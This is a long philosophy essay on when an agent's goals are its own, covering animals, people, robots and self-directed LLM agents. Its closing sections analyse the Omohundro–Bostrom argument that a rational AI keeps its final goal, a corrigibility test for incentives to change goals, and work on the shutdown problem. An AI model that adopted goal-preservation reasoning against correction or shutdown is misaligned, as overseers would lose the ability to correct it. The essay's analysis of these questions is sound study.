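The argument's weak point is its comparison of natural selection to an engineer. Desmond admits that selection "pre-decides" what animals do only in a metaphorical sense. Mayr held that a programmed individual can act purposefully but a historical process cannot. If he was right, the migrating bird has a purpose even though evolution has none. Unlike the lawnmower, the bird is not serving somebody else's goal when it flies to Africa.

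The test also excludes too many goals. A mother's wish to protect her son has evolutionary origins, and her wish to see him go to university probably comes in part from her own parents. If an outside origin disqualifies a goal, neither wish is hers. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* rejects this conclusion as implausible. Nobody would be autonomous if autonomy meant creating one's desires from nothing, so the entry requires only that people be able to assess their desires critically.

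Knowing that a goal came from someone's upbringing doesn't tell us whether they would disown it. The philosopher Gary Watson described people raised to think that divorce is always wrong, who still recoil from it after concluding that they have no reason to stay married. Others with the same upbringing might think it over and agree with their parents.

### When inherited goals conflict

Desmond accepts that natural selection may explain much goal-directed behaviour, but argues that agency begins where inherited goals don't determine what an animal does. Suppose a gazelle is grazing when a lion approaches. The gazelle has inherited tendencies to eat and to flee, but it can't do both, and neither goal always matters more. It hesitates, then runs or keeps grazing. In Desmond's view, the gazelle has made a choice that evolution didn't determine.

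Desmond's model of deliberation is a judge passing sentence, who starts without a fixed outcome, weighs the details of the case and then decides. A judge who had to take 25 per cent off for three mitigating circumstances and 30 per cent off for four would only be calculating, because whoever wrote the rule had already deliberated. A judge in a show trial doesn't deliberate either, because the outcome is already fixed. Desmond even denies that maximising utility is deliberation, since only arithmetic remains once every outcome has a score. The ideal agents that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner used to define intention would therefore not count as deliberating.

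The physical counterpart of deliberation is symmetry breaking. In a hot enough piece of iron, the atoms' magnetism has no preferred direction. As the iron cools, neighbouring atoms line up in a direction that nothing outside the iron favoured. One objection is that a rock balanced on a precipice also falls one way or the other, and nobody thinks it chose. Desmond answers that Newton's laws determine how the rock will respond to a gust of wind, whereas natural selection may not have determined how the gazelle will respond to this lion. But physical laws govern the gazelle as well, so this answer works only if we judge the rock by physics and the gazelle by evolution.

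A more serious objection is that the gazelle may have inherited a rule for resolving the conflict. Desmond lists facts that could affect what it does, such as its hunger, its speed, whether there is another water hole nearby and whether it has young to protect. An inherited rule could account for all of these, in which case the gazelle would only appear to deliberate. Desmond concedes this and says we have to decide case by case.

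The evidence so far is mostly inconclusive. Peahens seem to respond to at least six visible features of a peacock's train. They reject males with too few eyespots, but researchers have found no single feature that predicts which of the remaining males they will accept. Each peahen may weigh the features for herself, as Desmond suggests, or peahens may follow a complicated inherited rule that nobody has worked out. Bacteria pause when their receptors give conflicting signals, but researchers don't know whether selection has fixed what they do next.

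Desmond also argues that selection cannot have shaped responses to situations that never occurred before. But a rule can cover cases that nobody foresaw. A pocket calculator adds numbers that no one has ever added, and the second delivery robot finds routes that its programmers never considered. Desmond cites a 1999 proof that some planning problems with incomplete information are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve all of them. This may show that evolution can't have given gazelles the best answer to every such problem, but they could still be following a simple algorithm that usually works.

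Even if Desmond is right about the gazelle, it chose between food and safety but did not choose to have either goal. The model could make the choice the gazelle's own, but the gazelle would still have inherited both goals.

### Guidance from inside

Babcock and McShea look at where an agent's guidance is now, not where its goals came from. Two swimmers might both be moving away from a beach, one dragged by a rip current however hard he swims against it, and the other swimming out to escape the noise of children playing in the shallows. Babcock and McShea count both movements as goal-directed, but say only the second swimmer is moving away from the shore as an agent, because what guides her is mainly inside her.

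On this theory, a goal-directed thing always moves within something larger that guides it, called a field. Sunlight is a field for the dung beetle, and the current is one for the first swimmer. Fields can also lie inside an organism. The second swimmer's wish for quiet may be a large pattern of activity in her brain that guides smaller movement-control centres, which guide her muscles. All of these are parts of her, so she is guiding herself. Agency therefore comes in degrees. A beetle has more levels of internal guidance than a bacterium, and a person has more than a beetle.

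This test avoids the problem of upbringing. The second swimmer may have got her dislike of noise from her parents, but it is still her own dislike that moves her. It also doesn't matter whether earlier events made the dislike inevitable. Babcock and McShea follow Dennett in distinguishing what a person determines from what they control. Someone who throws dice determines how they land, through the force and angle of the throw, but doesn't control the result. Agency requires control, and an agent can have control even if everything it does has prior causes.

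Babcock and McShea say that a bacterium has more agency when it has no food gradient to follow, because nothing outside it then constrains where it goes. *Escherichia coli* swims in straight runs, separated by tumbles that turn it in a random direction. It makes longer runs where food is more concentrated, so on average it moves towards the food. Without a gradient it still runs and tumbles, but goes nowhere in particular. Babcock and McShea compare it in this state to a person who lives beyond the reach of any laws. They accept that the aimless bacterium will starve, and conclude that organisms do best when they give up some of their agency.

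Their own dice example counts against this. If the tumbles are random, nothing inside the bacterium controls which way it goes, so it determines its direction without controlling it, just as the thrower determines how the dice land without controlling the result. They could reply that the bacterium still controls its flagellum, the rotating filament that drives it. But it controls its flagellum in a food gradient too, so that reply would give it the same amount of agency in both places.

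Babcock and McShea also treat all outside influences alike. A rip current carries a swimmer out to sea just as it would carry a log, whereas a food gradient changes a bacterium's course only through the bacterium's own receptors and motor. They say that A controls B if changes in A reliably show up as changes in B. By that definition, the children's noise partly controls the second swimmer, and she would have more agency if she ignored it and swam about at random. It makes more sense to say that the noise informs her and the current overpowers her. An agent that responds to information about its surroundings has more control over where it ends up.

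Even with this correction, the location of the guidance is a poor test of whose goal an agent is pursuing. A dispatcher could steer a robot to the third floor by radio, or store the destination in its memory and let it steer itself. The guidance lies inside the robot only in the second case, but the dispatcher chose the destination in both. Location therefore helps identify what Castelfranchi called executive autonomy, the freedom to choose the means. Testing for location also attributes a little agency to hurricanes, as Babcock and McShea accept, because a hurricane's rotation shapes the eye inside it.

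### Staying in existence

On self-maintenance accounts, a goal is a system's own if pursuing it helps to keep the system in existence. Finding food is a bacterium's own goal by this standard, because a bacterium that fails to find food dies. Cutting grass is not a lawnmower's own goal, because missing a patch does the lawnmower no harm, and forming an eye is not a hurricane's, because the hurricane gains nothing from it.

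Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio defend a theory of this kind, which Babcock and McShea discuss. It relies on what Moreno and Mossio call closure, meaning that the parts of an organism depend on one another for their existence. In a cell, for example, the membrane holds in the chemicals whose reactions rebuild the membrane. Swimming towards food helps the cell get the material and energy this cycle needs. On Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde's account of minimal agency, an organism's actions likewise succeed or fail according to whether they help it continue to exist. If these accounts are right, bacteria have goals that do not depend on anyone assigning them.

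Babcock and McShea think Moreno and Mossio would probably deny that the aimless bacterium is acting as an agent, since its swimming is not helping to maintain it. This view is more plausible than calling the bacterium especially free, but it may be too strict, because a fox that searches an empty field for mice is surely acting even though it gains nothing from the search.

Desmond objects that natural selection has shaped each of the abilities by which an organism maintains itself, so the organism could still be a sophisticated automaton. This objection relies on the origin test again, so the same replies apply. Hurricanes are a harder case because they also maintain themselves, by drawing energy from warm air. Barandiaran and colleagues require an agent to regulate its exchanges with its surroundings, and defenders can reply that a hurricane doesn't do this. It doesn't turn round when it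 reaches cooler water, whereas a bacterium changes how it swims when food becomes scarce.

Some biologists doubt that agency is a useful concept. *Biological agency*, a paper in the *Journal of Evolutionary Biology*, argues that the concept has no research programme and that supporters make an unsound claim when they say neither physiological mechanisms nor natural selection can explain the agency of organisms. It finds no evidence that the concept could advance experimental work, and holds that feedback mechanisms which evolved by natural selection explain the same phenomena better. For instance, a biologist can describe how a bacterium's receptors control its motor, and why bacteria with this mechanism left more descendants, without saying that the bacterium has a goal of its own.

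Desmond shares part of this worry and argues that we should appeal to agency only to explain what existing concepts can't. The criticism is strong against anyone who treats agency as a cause in addition to the mechanisms. It doesn't refute the more modest view that food is good for the bacterium in a way that short grass is not good for the lawnmower, though that view may not help anyone predict what bacteria do.

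Self-maintenance works least well as an account of people's goals. A hunger striker refuses food for a cause, and someone else gives a kidney to a stranger. These are among the clearest examples of people acting on their own goals, yet they do nothing to keep the person alive. We could say that the hunger striker is maintaining her identity as a campaigner, but then we have to explain why campaigning is part of that identity and hunger is not. A natural answer is that she approves of her campaigning and doesn't want her hunger to decide what she does.

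### Approving of one's own motives

In 1971 Harry Frankfurt based a theory of persons on this kind of approval. He imagined three drug addicts who cannot resist their craving. The unwilling addict hates his craving and struggles against it. The willing addict is delighted with his and would try to revive it if it began to fade. The third takes the drug without ever considering whether he wants to be moved by the craving.

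All three have a first-order desire, which is a desire to do something. People can also have second-order desires, which are desires about their desires. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel the craving to understand her patients, without wanting to take any drugs. The unwilling addict, by contrast, wants his desire to stay off the drug to determine what he does. Frankfurt called this a second-order volition, and he called a creature without any such volitions a "wanton". He thought that all nonhuman animals and all very young children were wantons.

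A wanton need not be stupid or impulsive. The third addict may plan carefully how to get the drug, and he may hesitate between taking it and going without. So Desmond's gazelle could deliberate about the lion and still be a wanton, because it has no view on whether hunger or fear ought to move it.

This kind of approval, called endorsement, explains why the unwilling addict can feel that his craving isn't really his. The craving comes from his own body and guides him from the inside, but he doesn't want to act on it. The willing addict has the same craving but endorses it, which makes it his own. He couldn't give it up even if he wanted to, so Frankfurt denied that his will is free. A goal can therefore be an agent's own in this sense even if the agent can't drop it.

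### Who speaks for the person?

Watson objected in 1975 that a second-order volition is only another desire. Suppose the unwilling addict's wish to be free of his craving comes entirely from a puritan upbringing that he now finds absurd. He might have a third-order desire not to be moved by that wish, and we could then ask whether he endorses that desire too. Adding higher-order desires gives him more competing desires without showing which of them are his own.

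Frankfurt had foreseen the regress. He thought a person could end it by committing himself decisively to one of his desires, which leaves no further question for him to settle. Watson replied that this is arbitrary unless we know what gives the commitment its authority, and that if commitment makes a desire the person's own, the hierarchy of desires doesn't explain why it is his. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, Frankfurt later appealed to being satisfied with one's motives, meaning that one feels no restlessness or resistance. But an addict might feel no resistance only because he is too tired to keep fighting.

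Watson distinguished wanting something from valuing it. A person's values are the aims and principles they would defend, in a calm and honest moment, as part of a good life. People usually begin by asking what is worth doing, not which of their desires they want to act on. The regress can stop at a person's values because people can reject some of their values on the basis of others, but can't reject all of them at once, which would leave them nothing to judge by.

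An agent's values can leave a choice open. In an example from Jean-Paul Sartre, a young Frenchman has to choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French. He values both and can't rank them. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Structures of Agency*, Bratman's solution is that people adopt "self-governing policies" about how much weight to give different considerations when they deliberate. The young man can have a policy of giving more weight to joining the Free French without judging that their cause is better. Similarly, a man who often wants revenge can adopt a policy of giving that desire no weight.

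Bratman says a policy better represents where the man himself stands than the desires competing within him do, because plans connect what he does at different times. A plan he makes on Monday is about what he will do on Friday, and on Friday he looks back to it when he carries it out. On theories of personal identity descended from John Locke's, connections like these are part of what makes him the same person on both days. So when his policies control his desires, he himself controls them. Bratman (2017), in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, stresses that this doesn't require a "little person in the head" who is separate from the man's plans and desires and controls them.

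The 2017 paper also has a consequence for agents that change their goals. Suppose the young man decides to stay with his mother, then changes his mind and goes to fight. He governs himself at each moment, since he acts on something he values, but he governs himself less well over time than if he had stuck to his first decision. The same criticism doesn't apply to changing one part of a plan for a good reason. A law student who switches from criminal law to tort law because she has learned something new still has her plan to become a lawyer, and it would be stubborn of her not to switch.

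The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews doubts that these policies control as much as Bratman needs. A man may give no weight to the fact that he *desires* revenge and still reason that revenge is *justified*. These are different thoughts, even if the desire produced the second. De Mello Ribeiro argues in *Bratman, Autonomy, and Self-Governance* that there may be autonomous agents without such policies. For example, someone who stops to help a stranger may be acting on a goal of her own even if she has never settled how much weight to give strangers. Bratman has the best answer to Watson's question about authority, but he may have described only one of several ways people govern themselves.

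### When someone implants the approval

Suppose a surgeon secretly operates on a contented teacher and gives her an overwhelming desire to sell insurance. The surgeon also makes her approve of this desire and gives her a policy of putting it first. She wakes up delighted with her new goal and seems to endorse it as fully as anyone could, yet most people would say that the goal is really the surgeon's.

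Some theories imply that a goal can be a person's own even if someone else caused her to have it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) calls these theories coherentist, because they hold that a person governs herself if her motives fit her own point of view. On strict versions, it makes no difference how she came to have that point of view. Frankfurt took a similar view of responsibility. He described a willing addict, who wants to be moved by his desire for the drug. If someone else had deliberately made this man an addict, Frankfurt thought, both of them might be fully responsible for his taking the drug.

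Other philosophers also require the teacher to be responsive to reasons, so that she would give up selling insurance if, say, she learned that the policies were worthless. Still others require her to be able to examine her motives in light of her other beliefs and desires, and to change them if she finds they don't hold up. People whose education has left them unable to question their attitudes fail this second requirement, and the encyclopedia describes them as governed by their "programmers". On both views, manipulation matters mainly because it can impair the victim's ability to reconsider her goals.

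A more careful surgeon could leave that ability intact. Suppose the teacher finds out about the operation, spends a year thinking about it, talks to her family and old colleagues, and decides to go on selling insurance. It is much harder to deny that this goal is hers, even though she would never have had it without the surgeon. Her position is similar to that of a woman who took up the violin because her father made her and still plays thirty years later because she loves it.

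Incompatibilists, who think we can't govern ourselves if outside causes determine what we do, draw the opposite conclusion. They say the surgeon case only makes obvious what is wrong with every motive whose causes are beyond a person's control, including those that come from parents or genes. This view is consistent, but it has the same drawback as the origin test. If all our motives have such causes, none of us has ever had a goal of our own, and we can't use ownership to distinguish people from lawnmowers.

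The test that combines endorsement with an ability to reconsider therefore handles the human cases better than the other tests. But it makes part of the claim about brittleness true by definition. If a goal counts as an agent's own only when the agent could revise it for good reasons, then agents with their own goals can revise them. We still have to find out whether these agents revise their goals at the right times, and whether they do better as a result.

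### A courier, a bacterium and a robot

Suppose a manager orders a courier to take a parcel to the third-floor office. The courier would rather go to lunch, but she thinks that her job is worth doing and that it includes following reasonable orders. We can compare her with a bacterium swimming towards food and with version three of the delivery robot, which keeps to its plan until it learns that the delivery is impossible.

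Version four would do little better than version three. It evaluates its deliveries but may be unable to evaluate its standard for them, just as a wanton can judge which plan will get him the drug without judging his craving for it. We would have to know whether version four could reject its standard if it had a reason to.

| Is the goal the agent's own? | Courier under orders | Bacterium swimming towards food | Delivery robot, version three |
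|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | No, because her manager set the task. | No, if natural selection fixed its response. Desmond leaves room for a choice when signals conflict. | No, because the dispatcher set the task. |
| Location | Yes, because her own brain guides her there. | Partly. Babcock and McShea say that it shares control with the food gradient. | Mostly, because its map, plan and destination are in its memory. |
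| Self-maintenance | Only indirectly, through her wages. | Yes, because it needs food to survive. | No, because deliveries do nothing to keep the robot in existence. |
| Endorsement | Yes, as long as she approves of following the order and could change her mind. | No, because it has no attitudes towards its own motives. | No, because it checks whether it can deliver the parcel but not whether it should want to. |

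## Agents that evaluate, create and change their goals

An agent may have a goal of its own and still be unable to tell when it needs revising. To recognize this and respond, the agent has to notice how its actions are turning out, judge them by some standard, and then change its actions or its goal. Some animals can do this within limits, and researchers have built programs that do parts of it. It is less clear whether an agent could have a good reason to change the goal by which it judges everything else.

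### Mosquitoes, bumblebees and cheetahs

In *Self-directed Agents* (2001), the philosophers Wayne Christensen and C. A. Hooker describe agents that anticipate how an interaction with their surroundings will go and evaluate how well they are doing. These agents can improve their performance, and some can construct new goals. Christensen and Hooker contrast them with merely reactive agents, which can't modify their own way of responding, although natural selection or a designer may modify it.

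In *Interaction and Bio-Cognitive Order*, Hooker compares three animals. A mosquito finds blood by responding to chemical gradients. It doesn't anticipate the result or evaluate its search afterwards, so it can't learn to search better.

A bumblebee samples flowers, evaluates the nectar it gets, and learns which flowers currently offer the most. This makes it self-directed in a simple way. But according to Hooker, it can't learn to anticipate which species will flower where and when, and it can't acquire new standards or change how it learns.

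A cheetah picks out young or weak prey, stalks it from behind cover, and exploits the way the prey tends to dodge. Cubs have few of these skills, because a hunt depends on too many circumstances for genes to specify in advance. A failed hunt leaves a cub hungry, but the cub can't tell from its hunger what it did wrong. After enough failures, it learns not to break cover too soon. It now has its own standard for how close to get before running, which it can use to judge a stalk before the chase begins.

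Getting near enough is a new goal for the cub, but an instrumental one. In Hooker's theory, such learned standards get their authority from signals like hunger, which reflect what the body needs to keep going. The cub therefore creates goals that serve an end it inherited. Bees may learn more than Hooker allows, but adjusting a choice would still be different from acquiring a new standard.

### Learning what the problem is

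In *An interactivist-constructivist approach to intelligence*, Christensen and Hooker (2000) call the cub's way of learning "self-directed anticipative learning". They think it explains how agents solve problems that are vague at the start. In these "open problems", the agent at first can't recognise or act on the factors that determine success, according to KLI's *Self-Directedness, Learning and the Evolution of Intelligent Agents*, a description of a research project by Christensen.

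Hooker's example is a murder investigation, which we can fill in as follows:

1. The detective starts with a rough profile of the murderer. She suspects a lover.
2. The profile gives her something to expect and a method. She maps the victim's personal relationships, expecting to find a jealous partner.
3. She compares what she finds with what she expected. There is no jealous partner, but a receipt suggests that the victim had business debts.
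4. She revises the profile. The murderer may be a creditor.
5. The new profile gives her a new intermediate goal, to find out who was owed money, and a new method, which is to analyse the victim's accounts.
6. She returns to step 3 with more precise expectations, so she can locate her next mistake more easily.

Christensen and Hooker (2000), in *Anticipation in Autonomous Systems*, describe a "pushme-pullyou effect", in which better expectations make errors easier to find, and finding errors improves the expectations. For example, a detective gets better at investigating as she solves a case.

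The process fails if the agent revises too little at step 4. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports that AI agents proposed hypotheses that experts found cogent and interesting. When experiments falsified these hypotheses, the agents regularly made small changes but did not fundamentally rethink their approach or start again with a new one.

A delivery robot could learn in the same way as the detective. It might discover that a pile of uncollected post outside a door usually means the firm has gone, and start asking the caretaker about such offices before loading their parcels. Hooker would not call the robot fully self-directed, because on this theory evaluation begins with an organism's need to maintain itself. But the robot would waste fewer journeys while still pursuing the dispatcher's goal of delivering parcels. An agent can therefore become less brittle by learning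 new standards and instrumental goals, even if its final goal is still someone else's.

### Two meanings of autonomy

Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe, in *Autonomy*, distinguish two senses in which computer scientists call a program autonomous. One is independence, which is a matter of degree. In one 1999 scheme, an agent that makes every decision alone is fully autonomous, an agent that shares its decisions is less autonomous the larger the group, and an agent that only takes orders has no autonomy. Designers can adjust this kind of autonomy. For example, a new delivery robot might have to ask the dispatcher before every detour, then be free to choose its own route once the dispatcher trusts it.

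Luck and colleagues call an agent autonomous if it generates its own goals, which is close to what Castelfranchi called motivational autonomy. They treat this ability as all or nothing. A scientist who chooses her own topic but can't finish the paper without a colleague is still autonomous in this sense. A space probe that carries out its engineers' instructions for years without contact is highly independent, but it isn't autonomous because it generates no goals.

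If every agent got its goals from another agent, there would be no first source of goals. Luck and colleagues avoid this regress by tracing goals to motivations, such as hunger, curiosity or greed. Greed can give rise to the goal of robbing a bank, but it isn't itself a goal because it doesn't specify a state of affairs to bring about.

In their model, each motivation has a fixed or variable strength. Suppose a robot's hunger is 0.8 because its battery is low, and its curiosity is 0.5. It searches its store of known goals for the one that would most satisfy its motivations, chooses recharging, and goes to its charger. Charging lowers its hunger to 0.1, below its curiosity, so it then goes to explore the basement.

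The robot retrieves these goals from a store instead of inventing them, and its range of motivations is fixed. Luck and colleagues point out that designers can still guide such an agent by choosing what motivates it. They also say autonomy brings flexibility and robustness in changing, open environments. This is close to the claim that self-directed agents are less brittle, but Luck and colleagues don't test it.

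### Practising what improves fastest

Researchers call an agent autotelic if it sets its own goals and practises them. A typical training loop works like this:

1. The agent picks a goal. In some designs it can also invent one, or ask a language model to suggest one.
2. It tries to reach the goal and records whether it succeeded.
3. A learning algorithm adjusts the agent to make success more likely next time.
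4. The agent updates its estimate of how likely it is to succeed at each goal.
5. It works out where its estimates have changed most, and uses this to pick the next goal.

The quantity in step 5 is learning progress. Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, calculate it for a goal *g* as

progress(*g*) = | C_now(*g*) − C_earlier(*g*) |

where C is the agent's estimated probability of success. The agent then picks goals in proportion to their progress. Suppose it has three to choose from:

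| Goal | Earlier success | Success now | Progress | Chance of being picked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a plant | 95% | 96% | 0.01 | 4% |
| Grow a plant | 30% | 54% | 0.24 | 96% |
| Grow a lion when there is no water | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0% |

The agent will almost certainly practise growing plants. It has little left to learn about picking them up, and it can't learn to grow the lion because lions need food that can't grow without water. Once it has mastered growing plants, its progress on that goal will fall to zero and it will move on. The vertical bars make a loss of skill count as progress, so the agent also returns to goals it is forgetting.

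An agent that only followed this rule might never try a goal that looked hopeless at first. Gaven and colleagues therefore make it choose completely at random some of the time. Every choice is random at the start, and the proportion gradually falls to one in five. At that rate, the agent in the example would grow plants about 83 per cent of the time and still attempt the lion about 7 per cent of the time.

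Gaven and colleagues tested the method on a small language model in a text-based world with 25,000 goals, 80 per cent of which were impossible. Only 0.1 per cent involved growing carnivores, the hardest of the achievable tasks. An agent that chose goals at random would waste most of its time on impossible ones. Keeping a separate record for each goal doesn't help much, because the agent tries most goals too rarely to estimate its chance of success. The researchers instead trained a second copy of the language model to predict success, so that an attempt to grow one plant also changed the estimates for similar goals.

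After 500,000 attempts, the agent succeeded at least 90 per cent of the time in every category of possible goal. No other method did this without help from experts. A method that used experts' groupings of the goals learned faster, mainly because the experts had put all the impossible goals in one group, which made them easy to ignore.

Gaven and colleagues also replaced all the goals with unfamiliar ones during training. If the agent was learning to grow carnivores when the goals changed, it recognised the new carnivore goals as similar and carried on, doing about as well as the agent with expert groupings. If it had stopped making progress on anything, its estimates gave it no guidance, and the agent with expert groupings did better.

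This agent organises its own practice, but the experimenters supplied the goals it chooses from and decided what counts as achieving each one.

### Language models that set their own tasks

A language model can invent a goal by writing one down. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, tools for reading and writing files, and told it to be curious and to propose a task whenever the user didn't supply one. It solved its own tasks very well but chose them poorly. Over several runs it wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker and several programs that test whether a number is a perfect square, all common exercises in the texts models learn from.

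The agent also often set itself the same task in the next run if it hadn't recorded in its notes that the task was finished. When users asked for something more original, it followed the advice for one run but didn't retain it, because it hadn't written that down either. Nachkov and colleagues got the most varied tasks by encouraging the agent to store each task with its actions and the outcome.

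Some of these failures probably came from using such a small model. *Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026) used a much stronger one, Claude Opus 4.7, to control bodies on a simulated island with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Thirteen agents each spent thirty hours alone there without an assigned task. A program prompted them to begin, and to continue whenever they stopped. Every hour it reset the island and cleared each agent's working context, but the agents kept their notes.

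The agents climbed hills, built towers, went bowling with the rock and ran experiments. One laid out a different figure on the ground in each of 25 consecutive sessions. Another counted 50 cycles of juggling as a record, then noticed that the cycles had been too quick to be real catches. It cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules, so it was evaluating its standard of success as well as its performance. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) found that agents left without a task fell into three patterns: building projects, investigating themselves or philosophising.

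Cloos and colleagues then gave four one-hour tasks to the thirteen agents and to thirteen novices that used the same model but had no notes.

| Task | Agents with thirty hours' experience | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Build five-block towers | 8 of 13 built more than two | 2 of 13 built more than two |
| Put objects on the highest hill | 10.3 objects on average | 3.5 objects on average |
| Throw a block onto that hill from below | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
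| Build the tallest single tower | About the same as the novices | About the same as the experienced agents |

The notes accounted for these differences. One agent had written that throwing the rock hard enough creates new cubes. When the experimenters deleted every mention of this from its notes, the agent built two towers on average, down from six. Six agents also discovered that a block goes much higher if they throw it mid-jump, which the island's designers hadn't known.

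But the notes could also hurt performance. Two experienced agents built towers only four blocks high, lower than any novice's. One agent had wrongly recorded that it couldn't stack blocks reliably by placing them and should throw them instead. It built taller towers once the experimenters deleted this belief. A self-directed agent can therefore become brittle when a wrong lesson from an early failure stops it from trying the thing that would correct it.

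The experiment shows that time spent on self-chosen activities can be useful later, but not that choosing the activities mattered, because the novices had no experience of the island. To test that, Cloos and colleagues would have to compare their agents with others that had spent thirty hours on assigned tasks.

*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August et al., 2026) studied goal choice more directly. In the study, 175 people played a game about brewing potions. On each of 144 turns, they chose one of six potions and tried to find its recipe. Some recipes needed two ingredients and others four, and learning some of them helped with others. A surprise test at the end covered all six potions and two new ones, whose recipes players could work out from those they knew. Five language models each played a text version 50 times.

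People gradually explored the potions and learned to make them, each in their own way. Most of the models either found one recipe and kept using it or did surprisingly badly, and runs of the same model were very similar. Asking models to reason step by step or to imitate the human players helped only a little. The five models, which include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are no longer the strongest, but Molinaro and colleagues reached the same conclusions when the newer GPT-5.4 played the version of the game made for people.

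A player who brews the same potion 144 times succeeds almost every time until the test. The game didn't reward learning more recipes, so the models had not misunderstood their instructions. People explored anyway, which prepared them for an unannounced test. Agents that choose their own goals gain this advantage only if something makes them choose goals they can't yet achieve.

### Is curiosity a given goal?

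In these experiments, people supplied much of what made the agents explore. Gaven and colleagues wrote the formula for learning progress. Nachkov and colleagues included curiosity in the instructions, and say that no agent is completely open-ended because its design always constrains the goals it generates. The island agents had a file describing them as curious and easily bored. Cloos and colleagues also ran five agents without this file, but those agents would still have had whatever tendencies the model acquired in training.

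We could conclude that these agents have one given final goal, such as making progress, and that everything they choose to practise is a means to it. This fits Gaven and colleagues' agent fairly well. It can decide that growing plants is no longer worth practising, but not that learning progress is a poor reason to practise. *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning* (2025) distinguishes agents that plan and evaluate their own learning from agents in which a mechanism programmed by people controls this process. Gaven and colleagues' agent is somewhere in between, because it learns to estimate its own abilities but uses the estimates according to a fixed rule.

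However, people inherit curiosity too, and the goals it gives them still seem to be their own, just as a mother's inherited wish to protect her son still seems to be hers. If ownership depends on endorsement, whether people inherited their curiosity matters less than whether they could come to reject it, or at least overrule it when it misled them.

A fixed drive for learning progress can lead an agent to practise the wrong things. Suppose success at a goal depends purely on luck, and an agent succeeds in three of its first ten attempts and six of the next ten. Its estimated success rate has risen from 0.3 to 0.6, so it will keep practising something it can't learn. Learning progress also doesn't depend on whether a skill is useful. Like the dispatcher's order, the drive is given to the agent, but it is much less specific, so a change in the environment is less likely to leave the agent with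 nothing worthwhile to do.

### The case against changing a final goal

All the goals that these agents created or dropped could have been instrumental. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom have argued that a rational agent would normally keep its *final* goal. *Institutional AI* (2026) summarises their reason: an agent is more likely to act in the future to achieve its present final goals if it still has them then. The argument runs as follows:

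1. A rational agent judges every option by how well it serves its present final goal.
2. Replacing that goal is one of the options.
3. If the agent replaces the goal, it will stop working towards it, so the goal is less likely to be achieved.
4. So the agent will judge that it is better to keep the goal.

Bostrom's example is a machine that only wants to make paper clips. Suppose it considers rewriting itself to want staples instead. It expects to make a million paper clips if it keeps its goal and a thousand if it doesn't. It makes the decision while it still values only paper clips, so it keeps its goal, even though after the change it would count a warehouse full of staples as a success.

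Step 3 is usually true but has exceptions. Suppose a factory owner promises to make two million paper clips if the machine will want staples from then on. The machine should accept, because two million paper clips are better than one million by its present standard. Like the billionaire in Kavka's toxin puzzle, the factory owner offers a reward for having an attitude. A person can't simply decide to intend to drink the toxin, but a machine that can rewrite its own goals can make itself want staples.

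*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) gives a formal test of whether an agent's present goal gives it an incentive to change that goal. The test uses the present goal to value two futures, one in which the agent changes its goal and one in which it keeps it, and caps the value of the first at the value of the second. If the cap alters which actions are best, the incentive exists. In this case, the machine would get two million paper clips by changing its goal and one million by keeping it. The cap reduces the two million to one million, which makes keeping the goal as good as changing it. Keeping it was worse without the cap, so the machine had an incentive to change its goal.

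An agent with several final goals has more opportunities of this kind. A woman might care about her marriage, her friends and winning a chess title, but spend every evening on chess. She might achieve her present goals better overall if she stopped caring about chess. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that if staying in existence helps an agent achieve one of its goals, it doesn't follow that it helps the agent achieve its whole set of goals. Similarly, keeping a goal may help an agent achieve that goal without helping it achieve the whole set.

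Defenders of the argument can reply that the woman's real final goal is the overall standard by which she weighs marriage, friends and chess, and that she has no reason to change it. This reply assumes she has such a standard. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that people who make arguments like Bostrom's tend to imagine an agent with a single overriding goal. It holds that the many values implicit in the texts language models are trained on can't be reduced to one utility function. For example, when someone asks a language model how to tackle climate change, it typically lists several strategies rather than calculating the best one.

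### Goals that depend on beliefs

The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig thinks the argument rests on a mistaken view of goals. In *Fully autonomous AI*, he argues that an AI with a general understanding of the world and itself could well change its final goal.

People sometimes seem to change their final goals, as when someone gives up politics to devote herself to her family. Defenders of Omohundro and Bostrom's argument reply that evolution gave people a jumble of competing motives, so the politician never had a single final goal to change. It would also seem foolish for a machine to cover the universe in paper clips and never reconsider, but these defenders warn against assuming that it would share our idea of foolishness. Totschnig accepts that these replies have some force, and argues instead from two ways in which an agent's goal depends on its beliefs.

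One question is what the goal means. A machine that had used up all the world's paper and people to make paper clips would have to decide whether a bent piece of wire still counts as a paper clip when nobody can clip anything with it. Its answer will depend on its understanding of the world, which changes as it learns. A more technical definition wouldn't settle this permanently, since technical terms depend on scientific theories that may turn out to be wrong. An eighteenth-century chemist might have told a machine to collect phlogiston, the substance that burning materials supposedly gave off. A machine that knew modern chemistry would have to abandon the task or guess what the chemist would have wanted.

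This is a strong reason to doubt that designers can fix a goal permanently by writing it down carefully, but a weaker argument that the machine chooses a new goal. The machine may only be working out what its old goal requires, much as a judge applies an old law to a new kind of case. Totschnig thinks the result would be so unpredictable that we should treat it as the machine deciding on its own goal. But being unpredictable doesn't make a machine self-directed, because it could reinterpret its goal in surprising ways without ever evaluating whether the goal was worth pursuing.

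Totschnig also argues that a general intelligence would ask this question. It would understand that people set goals to serve some value, and that a goal that serves none is pointless. It would therefore adopt only goals that seemed valid according to the values it recognised, whether values come from the objective world, reason, evolution or the agent's own will.

The best reply is that an agent can understand a standard without caring about it. An anthropologist can learn what a taboo forbids, and why people obey it, without feeling bound by it. Similarly, a machine could understand why people think paper clips should serve a purpose and go on making them regardless.

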